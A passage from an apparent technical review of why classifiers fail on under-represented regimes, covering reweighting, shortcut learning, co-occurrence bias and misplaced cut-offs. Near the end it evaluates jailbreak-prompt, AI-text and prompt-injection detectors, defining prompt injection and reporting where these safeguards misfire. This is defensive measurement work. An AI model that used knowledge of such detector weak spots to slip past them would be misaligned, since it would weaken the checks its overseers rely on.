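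A developer who cannot get more examples of a rare regime can try giving the existing ones more weight. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a number, commonly 1 divided by its regime's share of the training set, so that every regime counts equally in the total loss. In the earlier example, each night photograph would get a weight of 100 and each daytime one about 1.01. The adjustment that helped at night and did slight harm by day would then lower the total loss.

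Giving rare examples more weight in the loss works for a small classifier that has to get some examples wrong, because the weights influence which ones. It has little effect on a large network that fits every training example, because the network's loss on the rare examples is already close to zero and stays small even when multiplied by 100.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 pictures, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to how many test pictures the networks labeled as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave a test picture the same label, similar to the 78% among networks that differed only in their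 random starting points.

Theoretical work on simpler, linear networks suggests why the effect of weighting examples fades during training. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, training gradually moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on how heavily each one is weighted. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later developed a formal account of the fading effect in deep networks.

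In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) show why re-weighting the loss helps early in training. They trained a small network on 100 examples each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. Without re-weighting, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the common from the rare ones by step 150, but it could not tell the rare digits apart until step 183. With re-weighting, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, a distinction between rare classes takes about $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to learn as one between common classes, where $R$ is the ratio of common to rare class size (10 here). Re-weighting removes this delay, but training reaches the same result in the end with or without it.

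How much this matters depends on how long a developer trains the model. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of the weights also faded in BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, but the effect took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four passes, so the weights can still make a difference.

### What partly restores the effect

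Large networks fail on rare groups only when tested on new data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks on Waterbirds, on celebrity photographs sorted by hair colour (CelebA), and on MultiNLI's sentence pairs. With ordinary training, accuracy on the training examples was at least 99.9% even in the worst group. On test examples, accuracy in the worst group was 60.0% for Waterbirds, 41.1% for CelebA and 65.7% for MultiNLI, although average accuracy was between 82.5% and 97.3%.

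They also tried group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the training loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. On CelebA, this made no difference with standard settings because the network already fitted every group. It worked much better when they kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong L2 penalty, which discourages large parameter values, or with early stopping, which ends training sooner. With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3% accuracy in CelebA's worst group.

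Regularization alone does not help rare groups. With ordinary training, a strong L2 penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%. The network could no longer fit every training example, and errors on the rare groups added the least to the unweighted loss.

The table shows worst-group test accuracy after Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues had searched for good settings for each method.

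| Dataset | Smallest group, share of training set | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land, 1.2% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Blond men, 0.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | True sentences with a negation, 0.7% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Both methods reduced accuracy on typical cases, lowering average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The researchers decided when to stop training by checking worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so a developer copying this method needs further labelled examples of the rare group. On MultiNLI, reweighting did slightly worse than ordinary training even with this stopping rule.

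Using a smaller network can also reduce errors on rare groups. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes on CelebA with reweighted examples. The smallest had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit every training example had a worst-group error of over 60%, though their average error was lower. The large networks had in effect memorised the rare examples without learning anything that applied to new ones. In simulations, this happened only when the data also contained a strong shortcut that worked for the common groups.

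Discarding common examples until the groups are the same size worked better for large networks than reweighting did, but it can mean losing most of the dataset. A large network trained on the remaining examples, less than 5% of the data, did about as well as a small one trained on all of it, both on average and in the worst group. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that removing examples of a class changed a network's predictions when reweighting did not.

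A less wasteful method keeps the trained network and retrains only its last layer on held-out examples. The original version requires equal numbers of examples from every group, according to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). Weighting the examples can work instead, since one layer has far fewer parameters than a whole network, but choosing the weights is not simple. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) derives the best weights for a simplified two-class problem. They are the usual ratio of class shares plus a correction that depends on the minority's share and the layer's ratio of parameters to examples. If the minority's share is too small for the number of parameters, no weight can bring its error down to the majority's.

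Some weighting schemes also move errors from one group to another. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation using medical data in which 13.5% of a minority group had a condition, compared with 10% of the majority. The classifiers were trained with a common scheme that weights examples to make group and diagnosis statistically independent. Because illness is more common in the minority, the scheme gives sick minority patients a weight below 1 (about 0.79 if the minority is a fifth of the data). The share of these patients that the classifiers missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority group members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the two groups' miss rates became more similar, so the result looked like an improvement in fairness.

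### Why weights cannot fill a gap

Even when reweighting works, it adds no information. Giving 100 night photographs a weight of 100 each also makes anything odd about them count 100 times as much. If a classifier's true error at night is 26%, an estimate from 100 photographs has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for 10,000 different night photographs. In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, reweighting and group DRO helped most when a group had a very small share of the training set, but they helped less than a better mix of examples did.

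Reweighting does nothing for a regime that is absent from the training data. The regime's contribution to the total loss is its weight times the sum of its losses, and that sum is zero when there are no examples. The usual rule for choosing the weight also fails, because it divides by the regime's share of the data, which is zero. Group DRO cannot minimise the loss of a group that has no examples, and cutting every group to the size of the smallest would leave an empty dataset. A developer who wants the classifier to learn from the missing regime has to get examples from elsewhere.

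## How missing counterexamples teach a classifier the wrong rule

A classifier can also fail in a coverage gap because it learned a rule that works everywhere else. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and in its training photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The rules "animals with humps are camels" and "animals on sand are camels" both fit every example. They disagree only about cows on sand and camels on grass, which the dataset doesn't contain.

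If cows are the only animals shown on grass in the training images, a classifier can use the background as a shortcut for identifying them. A cow on sand would be a counterexample, which is a training example that the shortcut labels wrongly. Without counterexamples, the right rule doesn't achieve a lower training loss than the shortcut, and training tends to favour whichever feature lowers the loss fastest.

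### Cows, camels and logistic regression

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows how this happens. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a score $z$, and converts the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let the shape feature be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and the background feature $+2$ for grass and $-2$ for sand. The background gets larger numbers because it fills more of the picture. The score for "cow" is

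$$z = w_{\text{shape}}\,x_{\text{shape}} + w_{\text{back}}\,x_{\text{back}}.$$

The score for a cow on grass is $w_{\text{shape}} + 2w_{\text{back}}$. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, so it raises the background's weight twice as fast as the shape's. Once the classifier gives typical photographs the right label with 99% probability, the weights are 0.92 for shape and 1.84 for background. A cow on sand then scores $0.92 - 2 \times 1.84 = -2.76$, so the classifier gives "cow" a probability of only 6%. The classifier would still label every photograph correctly in a test set split from the same collection.

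A counterexample lowers the background's weight sharply because the classifier is confidently wrong about it. At the weights above, one cow on sand lowers the weight 94 times as much as one cow on grass raises it. The table shows the weights that training converges to with different shares of counterexamples. Training uses a small L2 penalty (0.00544 times the sum of the squared weights) because the weights would otherwise keep growing.

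| Counterexamples in training set | Shape weight | Background weight | Probability of right label, typical cases | Probability of right label, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1.84 | 99.0% | 6% |
| 1% | 1.82 | 1.24 | 98.7% | 34% |
| 5% | 2.60 | 0.73 | 98.3% | 76% |
| 50% | 3.29 | 0 | 96.4% | 96% |

The classifier starts labelling counterexamples correctly when they make up about 1.7% of the training set. This small share is enough because the shape feature is already available, and the counterexamples only have to make it more useful than the background. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that rare examples have little influence on training, since the classifier doesn't have to learn anything complicated from them here.

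Real photographs contain thousands of irrelevant details, and a classifier can use these to memorise a few counterexamples while still relying on the shortcut for everything else. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that this can happen even in a linear model with more training examples than features. In their simplified problem, training approaches the widest-margin boundary in the long run, and that boundary gives the shortcut more influence than the right feature.

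Without the irrelevant details, the widest-margin classifier in the cow example would not use the background if the data included any counterexamples. But training might take a very long time to reach that classifier. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a result that gradient descent approaches the widest margin at a rate of $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. At that rate, going from a thousand steps to a million would only halve the remaining distance.

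Data can also contain several shortcuts, and counterexamples to one may leave the others intact. *Peel, Don't Whack* proves this for an extreme case in which the training data balance out some shortcuts but not others, and include wrongly accepted examples on which the right feature misleads. The widest-margin classifier then depends entirely on the remaining shortcuts, and its accuracy falls to zero on inputs where they all indicate the wrong label.

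### Word overlap in language inference

The best-known case of missing counterexamples comes from language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied classifiers trained on MultiNLI (MNLI), which has 392,702 training pairs. In each pair, as in SNLI, the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

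They suspected that classifiers were using three rules based on overlapping words. None of the rules is valid, but each usually gives the right answer in MNLI:

| Rule: the second sentence follows if... | Pair on which the rule fails | MNLI pairs that support it | MNLI pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| all its words appear in the first (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
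| it is an unbroken string of words from the first (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the first (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. The 261 pairs that contradict the broadest rule make up 0.07% of the training set. Of these, 133 are weak evidence against the rule because they have a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A classifier can get these right with a second shortcut (a negation in only the first sentence means a contradiction) and still apply the overlap rule everywhere else.

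Because MNLI covers several genres of text, McCoy and colleagues suspect that any dataset in which crowd workers write the sentences would have the same shortage of counterexamples.

To find out which rules classifiers had learned, they built a challenge set called HANS, which includes the kind of examples missing from the standard test set. They wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. Classifiers only have to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, so guessing would score 50%.

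The table gives the accuracy of four models, in percent. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN uses a diagram of each sentence's grammar. BERT was one of the best language models at the time.

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, rule gives right answer (overlap / subsequence / constituent) | HANS, rule gives wrong answer (overlap / subsequence / constituent) |
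|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

BERT averaged about 55% over all six parts of HANS, barely better than guessing. Its errors were almost all in one direction, as they would be if it were using the rules. If the sentences had simply been confusing, BERT would have made errors in both directions.

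Unlike the classifiers, crowd workers were about equally accurate on a sample of HANS whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or didn't (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%. The sentences are harder than MNLI's for people too, but people apparently don't use the overlap rules to judge them.

BERT's accuracy also varied with the type of sentence pair. It was 0% when the second sentence swapped the first's subject and object ("The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor"), but about 50% on clauses that follow words like "if" and "unless".

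BERT did poorly on swapped sentences even though it does well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that it probably had the grammatical information but had not learned from MNLI how to apply it to inference. They also found that adding counterexamples to the training data nearly eliminated BERT's errors on HANS, which is further evidence that the original data largely caused them.

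### Objects without their usual neighbours

Some objects usually appear together in photographs, which gives a model a similar shortcut. It can use a microwave as evidence that the blurry object beside it is a toaster. This often helps, but it can cause errors when a toaster appears somewhere unusual.

*Stranger Things* measures how strongly two kinds of object go together in COCO, using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If $p(i)$ is the share of photographs that contain object $i$, and $p(i,j)$ the share that contain both $i$ and $j$, then

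$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}.$$

The top of the fraction compares how often the two objects appear together with how often they would by chance. The bottom scales the result to between $-1$ and $1$, so that scores for common objects like people and rare ones like toasters are comparable. A value of 0 means the two objects appear independently, and a value of 1 means they always appear together.

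Suppose a collection has 100,000 photographs, of which 2,000 show a microwave, 500 show a toaster and 200 show both. By chance, 10 would show both, so the actual count is 20 times as many, and the NPMI is $\log 20 / (-\log 0.002) = 3.00/6.21 = 0.48$. If 10,000 photographs showed a car, 50 of them would also show a toaster by chance. If only 5 did, the NPMI would be $\log 0.1/(-\log 0.00005) = -0.23$.

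For each of COCO's 80 categories, the researchers ranked the other objects by NPMI and took roughly the top fifth as typical partners and the bottom fifth as atypical ones. A photograph of a toaster went into the typical split if it showed at least one typical partner and no atypical ones, and into the atypical split if the reverse was true. They then discarded typical photographs until the two splits were about the same size.

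Models from five families did worse on the atypical split. The families included detectors trained to find COCO's objects, detectors that search for whatever a text describes, and multimodal language models. The gaps ranged from 5.4 points for a large version of the detector Co-DINO to 11.0 for OpenCLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures. These figures are only roughly comparable because the models' scores measure somewhat different things. The splits are small, with 465 typical and 389 atypical photographs covering 64 categories. Of these categories, 28 have fewer than three atypical photographs.

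COCO's own statistics determine which photographs count as atypical, which introduces some circularity. When the researchers re-sorted them using NPMI from another dataset, Objects365, the gaps shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points but remained for every model they rechecked.

Larger collections of training data did not help. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, had a gap of 9.5 points, while OpenCLIP, trained on about 2 billion, had a gap of 11.0. A bigger collection from the web presumably still shows most toasters in kitchens. Larger models had smaller gaps when the pretraining data stayed the same, but the gaps never closed.

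### Testing combinations that photographs lack

Unusual real photographs might be harder for reasons unrelated to an object's neighbours, such as smaller objects or more clutter. The researchers therefore built STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 artificial scenes in which they could choose the objects.

Each scene was given a main object and up to five partners, either all typical or all atypical. A language model (or, for some scenes, a simple program) arranged the objects, and the language model described the layout in a caption. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, then drew the scene. Other models labelled the objects and rejected scenes with missing or unwanted ones. Fewer than half of the scenes passed. For any given number of partners, the median object size was almost the same in typical and atypical scenes.

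The researchers fine-tuned DINOv3, a large image model, on COCO and measured its F1, a score that falls when the model misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. When the main object was alone, an unusual background did not lower F1, which was 92.0 compared with 91.3 on a natural background. But F1 was only 48.0 when the main object appeared with four objects it doesn't typically appear with, compared with 88.6 when it appeared with four typical ones.

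In a test on an earlier version of the benchmark, volunteers listed everything they could see in 200 scenes. They named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it appeared alone and 97.3% of scenes where it appeared with objects that rarely or never accompany it in COCO's training photographs. On the same scenes, the fine-tuned DINOv3 recognised the main object in 98.0% of those where it was alone and 67.0% of those with the unusual combinations. People could evidently recognise the objects, so bad drawing can't explain the model's failures.

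### Pasting in unlikely partners

If a model fails because it has never seen a toaster beside a giraffe, a developer can make such pictures by pasting a giraffe into a photograph of a toaster. Earlier copy-and-paste methods took little or no account of what was already in the photograph. The researchers' version, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling (AAS), favours unlikely partners. It takes the largest object in a photograph as the main object, $a$, and chooses a kind of object to paste, $j$, with probability proportional to

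$$\exp\big(3.5\,A(a,j)\big), \qquad A(a,j) = \frac{1-\text{NPMI}(a,j)}{2},$$

where $A$ is 1 for pairs that never appear together. With the invented counts above, a photograph of a toaster would be 3.5 times as likely to get a car as a microwave, and about 13 times as likely to get a giraffe.

AAS takes a model already trained with ordinary pasting and adds 7,805 generated scenes with unlikely combinations to only the last part of its training. It then averages the resulting weights with those of a model that finished its training with ordinary pasting alone to produce the final model.

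The largest improvements were for DINOv3. The table compares standard training with ordinary pasting (a method called XPaste) and with XPaste plus AAS.

| Training | Overall F1, real photographs | Gap, real photographs | Gap, STRANGE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.9 | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| XPaste | 82.1 | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| XPaste and AAS | 82.5 | 3.9 | −0.8 |

Compared with standard training, the full method narrowed the gap by 1.6 points on real photographs and 23.0 on synthetic scenes without lowering the overall score. Ordinary pasting alone achieved nearly all of this. Averaged over four training runs, the gap on real photographs was 4.2 with XPaste and 4.1 with AAS added. The preference for unlikely partners helped Co-DINO more clearly, raising its scores on atypical synthetic scenes by 1.7 to 2.9 points. Overall performance usually didn't drop, although Co-DINO with XPaste and AAS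 scored 51.4 on COCO, slightly below the 51.8 from standard training.

The two reductions differ so much partly because the synthetic gap started four times as large. A real photograph counts as atypical if it shows one unlikely partner, but in a synthetic scene every partner has to be unlikely, and about half of the atypical pairings never occur in COCO's training photographs.

Pasting closed the whole synthetic gap but only 29% of the real one. Pasted pictures resemble STRANGE-Bench scenes in that both put unrelated objects together. Some of the cut-outs also came from an image generator closely related to the benchmark's, and the extra scenes for AAS came from the same pipeline as the benchmark. That similarity in style is probably not the main explanation, because a method that pasted only cut-outs from real photographs still reduced the synthetic gap from 22.2 to 4.3. The gains also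 persisted for kinds of object absent from the extra scenes.

Much of the gap on real photographs probably has other causes. The captions for the synthetic scenes asked for every object to be fully visible, whereas an object in an unusual real photograph may be small or half hidden, and pasting a giraffe beside a toaster doesn't make half-hidden toasters easier to recognise. The method also barely narrowed DINOv3's gap on real photographs from Objects365, from 7.9 to 7.7 points. The 23-point figure is good evidence that models can learn to ignore the objects around the one they are classifying, but it is a poor guide to how much this would help on ordinary photographs.

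The researchers also tried removing an object's neighbours instead of adding new ones. In photographs with exactly two kinds of object, they erased one kind and filled in the hole. This narrowed the synthetic gap only from 20.0 to 18.2 points and widened the real one from 4.8 to 5.2. The cow example suggests why. Only a cow on sand lowers the background's weight. A cow on a blank background has a background feature of 0, so it leaves the weight unchanged.

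### The learner matters too

Training data alone don't determine which rule a classifier learns. In the HANS experiment, SPINN did better than Decomposable Attention and ESIM on counterexamples to two of the three rules, although all three models learned from the same MNLI pairs. The data must have contained some evidence against the rules that only SPINN could use.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that the usual way of training classifiers contributes to the problem. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the input, $p(y \mid x)$. Once a shortcut lets it label most examples confidently, their loss is close to zero and they have little effect on further training. A generative classifier instead learns how probable each input is given the label, $p(x \mid y)$, and then chooses the label with the largest $p(x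 \mid y)\,p(y)$. To do this well, it has to model the whole input, both the animal and the background.

For text, Li and colleagues train a language model to predict comments that begin with a marker for their label. To classify a new comment, they try each marker and choose the one that makes the comment most probable. For images, they use a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. To classify a new picture, they add noise to it and choose the label that helps the model remove the noise most accurately.

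Naive Bayes, a simple generative classifier, shows how this could help with the cows and camels. It counts how often each feature occurs with each label and treats the features as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the training set has 1,000 cows and 1,000 camels, and 5% of each are counterexamples. Shape always matches the label, and background matches it 95% of the time. If the classifier adds one to each count to avoid zeros, a cow's shape multiplies the odds of "cow" by 1,001, while sand divides them by about 19. The classifier therefore gives a cow on sand a 98% probability of being a cow, compared with 76% for the logistic regression above. How prominent the background is makes no difference, because naive Bayes weighs a feature only by how consistently it occurs with the label.

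Li and colleagues tested generative classifiers on Waterbirds, CelebA and three other benchmarks. Camelyon contains tissue slides, with test slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. FMoW contains satellite images, and CivilComments contains online comments to be classified as toxic or not. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Usual" means test data like the training data, and "hard" means the new hospital for Camelyon and the worst group or region for the others.

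| Benchmark | Ordinary classifier, usual | Ordinary classifier, hard | Generative classifier, usual | Generative classifier, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better on the hard cases in all five benchmarks. They also beat three methods designed to reduce shortcut use, though on CelebA the best of these came within half a point. None of the methods used group labels. Group DRO, which needs them, reached higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA in experiments by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, but the two studies trained their models differently.

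In a further experiment on CivilComments, Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the training objective by training the same language model in three ways. When the model learned only to predict the label from the comment, its worst-group accuracy was 35.7%. When it also learned to predict the words of the comment, with the label at the end, it scored 35.4%, so learning about language in general did not help. When the label came first and the model had to predict the words from it, worst-group accuracy rose to 61.4%, but accuracy on the usual test data fell from 91.4% to 79.8%.

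Generative classifiers are also slow. The image versions make 100 noisy copies of each picture and run the model on every copy once for each possible label, which Li and colleagues say takes too much computation to be practical.

Generative classifiers don't always rely on the right feature either. Li and colleagues compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative method, on artificial data in which a shortcut feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time. When the right feature was very consistent, the generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When they made the right feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both the usual and the hard cases.

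Even a generative classifier needs data in which the right feature, such as an animal's shape, is more reliable than a shortcut, such as the background. If the training set has no cows on sand or camels on grass, background predicts the label as reliably as shape does. For a cow on sand, naive Bayes then multiplies the odds of "cow" by 1,001 for the shape and divides them by 1,001 for the sand, so it gives "cow" a probability of 50%.

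## Why a cut-off set on common cases fails elsewhere

A classifier can also fail in a coverage gap even when it ranks the inputs there well. Developers usually choose the cut-off from the scores of typical cases. In the gap, all the scores may be higher or lower. The positives still tend to score above the negatives, but the old cut-off no longer falls between them.

Suppose that in typical cases the negatives' scores are normally distributed around 0 and the positives' scores around 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A developer who accepts a 5% false positive rate sets the cut-off at 1.645. The table shows how that cut-off performs on two other kinds of cases, one where every score is one point higher and one where every score is one point lower.

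| Regime | False positive rate | Positives caught | AUROC within the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cases | 5% | 91% | 0.983 |
| All scores 1 point higher | 26% | 99% | 0.983 |
| All scores 1 point lower | 0.4% | 64% | 0.983 |

Moving the cut-off by one point in the direction the scores shifted would restore the original error rates. AUROC stays the same throughout because it depends only on the order of the scores, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out. A high AUROC and bad error rates within a regime therefore suggest that the cut-off is wrong for that regime. AUROC has to be measured within each regime because pooling regimes mixes up the ranking. A positive from the low-scoring regime above outranks a negative from the high-scoring one only 76% of the time.

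### When positives become rarer

Developers often read a classifier's score as a probability, expecting 80% of the inputs that score 0.80 to be positive. Whether this is true depends on how common positives are. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of positives and negatives, then tests it on 10,000 of each. About 400 positives and 100 negatives score around 0.80, so the score is accurate. The developer then uses the classifier on 20,000 inputs, of which only 260 (1.3%) are positive. If the same share of each class scores around 0.80 as before, about 10 positives and 197 negatives will get that score, so an input with that score has only about a 5% chance of being positive.

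The general correction uses odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an input is positive equal the prior odds (the odds before looking at the input) times a factor for how much more often such an input occurs among positives than among negatives. If only the share of positives changes, from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ to $\pi_{\text{new}}$, that factor stays the same, so

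$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}.$$

A score of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4. The prior odds were 1 in training and are $0.013/0.987 = 0.0132$ in use. The new odds are $4 \times 0.0132 = 0.053$, and the new probability is $0.053/1.053 = 0.05$. *Shift Happens* (2021) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) give versions of this correction for any number of classes.

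With two classes, the correction keeps the scores in the same order, so it has the same effect as moving the cut-off. A developer who wants to flag only inputs that are more likely positive than not would have to raise the cut-off on the original scores from 0.5 to 0.987.

The correction assumes the label shift described earlier, in which the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. This assumption would hold if a screening clinic had a smaller share of sick patients than a hospital, but sick patients' X-rays looked alike in both places, and so did healthy patients' X-rays. It would fail if the clinic's sick patients had earlier disease with fainter signs on the X-ray. The correction also requires the original scores to be accurate probabilities on the old data, and many classifiers' scores are not.

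Error rates can help a developer check the assumption. The false positive rate and the share of positives caught are each measured within one class, so a pure label shift leaves both unchanged at a fixed cut-off, but it changes the share of alarms that are correct. With the typical-case error rates above, 95% of alarms are correct when half the inputs are positive, but only 19% are when 1.3% are positive. If the false positive rate has risen, the negatives have changed, and correcting for the share of positives won't fix that.

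The developer may not know the new share of positives. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) addresses how to estimate it after deployment. A simple method is to count alarms. If a classifier has a 5% false positive rate and catches 91% of positives, and it flags 6.1% of new inputs, the share of positives is about $(6.1-5)/(91-5) = 1.3\%$. But this method, like the correction, assumes that the classifier's error rates haven't changed. If there were no positives and the false positive rate had risen to 6.1%, the developer would get the same estimate.

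### When the inputs themselves change

Safety detectors for chatbots can give many more false alarms on real users' messages than on curated example prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules. They set each detector's cut-off to give a 5% false positive rate on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then measured false alarms on harmless prompts from real users. One detector's false positive rate on the real users' prompts was between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model it monitored.

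The cut-off ended up too low because Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts. This may be partly because Dolly had also supplied some of the harmless examples that this detector compares new prompts with. The small number of prompts used to set the cut-off did not explain the false alarms, since equally small samples of real users' prompts gave cut-offs with fewer of them.

In Fomin's experiment, described in the first section, the scores shifted in the other direction. The best single cut-off for datasets left out of the probe's training was 0.01, not the usual 0.5. Using it raised F1, which falls with both misses and false alarms, from 0.793 to 0.848. Many malicious prompts from unfamiliar datasets must have scored close to zero but higher than most of the harmless ones. Finding this cut-off required labels for the left-out datasets, and a developer facing a new kind of input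 may not have labels for it.

### AI-text detectors on short news

In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, a study of detectors for AI-written text, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) show how a misplaced cut-off differs from poor ranking. They fine-tuned two language models, DistilBERT and the larger RoBERTa, on HC3 Plus. This dataset contains human and ChatGPT answers to questions, along with paraphrases, summaries and translations. They also trained RoBERTa on artem9k, a more varied dataset that includes Reddit posts, other web text, and the output of several older language models.

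The detectors were tested on 1,199 news articles by people and 3,597 by the language models Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, which were told to write like a local reporter. All the articles were cut to about 150 words. The table gives results at a cut-off of 0.5.

| Detector | Training data | False positive rate | AI texts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | HC3 Plus | 0.08% | 46.0% | 0.896 |
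| RoBERTa | HC3 Plus | 43.37% | 99.7% | 0.806 |
| RoBERTa | artem9k | 0.08% | 48.0% | 0.995 |

With HC3 Plus, RoBERTa wrongly flagged 520 of the human articles and missed 10 AI articles. With artem9k, it wrongly flagged only one but missed 1,877. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 61% because three quarters of the test articles were AI-written. In a school where AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the same error rates would reverse the ranking. The HC3 Plus version would falsely accuse about 390 students and have an accuracy of 61%, while the artem9k version would falsely accuse about one and have an accuracy of 95%. The artem9k version is clearly better for a teacher, though it would still miss half the AI essays, a rate that a moderator trying to remove AI spam might find unacceptable.

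But the classifier with more varied training didn't have to miss half the AI articles. An AUROC of 0.995 means that, on average, only 0.5% of the human articles score above a given AI article, so at most a tenth of the AI articles can have 5% or more of the human articles above them. A cut-off that flagged 5% of the human articles would therefore catch about 90% or more of the AI ones. For RoBERTa trained on HC3 Plus, given the AUROC and error rates in the table, a cut-off with a 5% false positive rate could catch at most about 63%. Morloher and colleagues likewise attribute the low detection rate after artem9k training to a misplaced cut-off, and the false alarms after HC3 Plus training to the classifier being unable to separate the two kinds of text.

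The reason the ranking improved is less clear. The two training sets differ in variety and in which language models wrote the AI texts, and the researchers trained each detector only once. DistilBERT and RoBERTa made opposite kinds of error after training on the same HC3 Plus data, so the training data alone don't determine which way the scores will shift.

A single new cut-off would not suit every kind of text. At a cut-off of 0.5, the artem9k detector missed half the AI news articles. When Morloher and colleagues tested it at the same cut-off on introductions to Wikipedia articles, it wrongly flagged 339 of 2,000 human-written ones (16.95%). The AI texts in this test came from a different language model, but that can't explain false alarms on human writing. Lowering the cut-off to catch more AI news articles would also flag more of the human-written introductions.

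El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, found a milder version of this failure in simple classifiers based on 284 measures of style and grammar. When they trained and tested classifiers on the same type of text and the same language model, AUROC averaged 0.989, and the average share of each class identified correctly was 95.4%. When training included neither the type of text nor the family of language model used in testing, AUROC fell only to 0.951, but that share fell to 80.8%. They note that scores can shift relative to the cut-off while their ranking stays comparatively stable.

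### Prompt-injection detectors on code and legal text

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a text so that a language model will follow them instead of its original ones. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested two detectors of such instructions on four specialised kinds of text, with 250 harmless and 250 malicious examples of each. One was a fine-tuned DistilBERT, and the other, TF-IDF, applied logistic regression to counts of words and word pairs. The table gives their results at a cut-off of 0.5. Recall is the share of malicious texts caught.

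| Kind of text | DistilBERT, false positive rate | DistilBERT, recall | TF-IDF, false positive rate | TF-IDF, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Legal | 25.4% | 99.2% | 25.2% | 96.8% |
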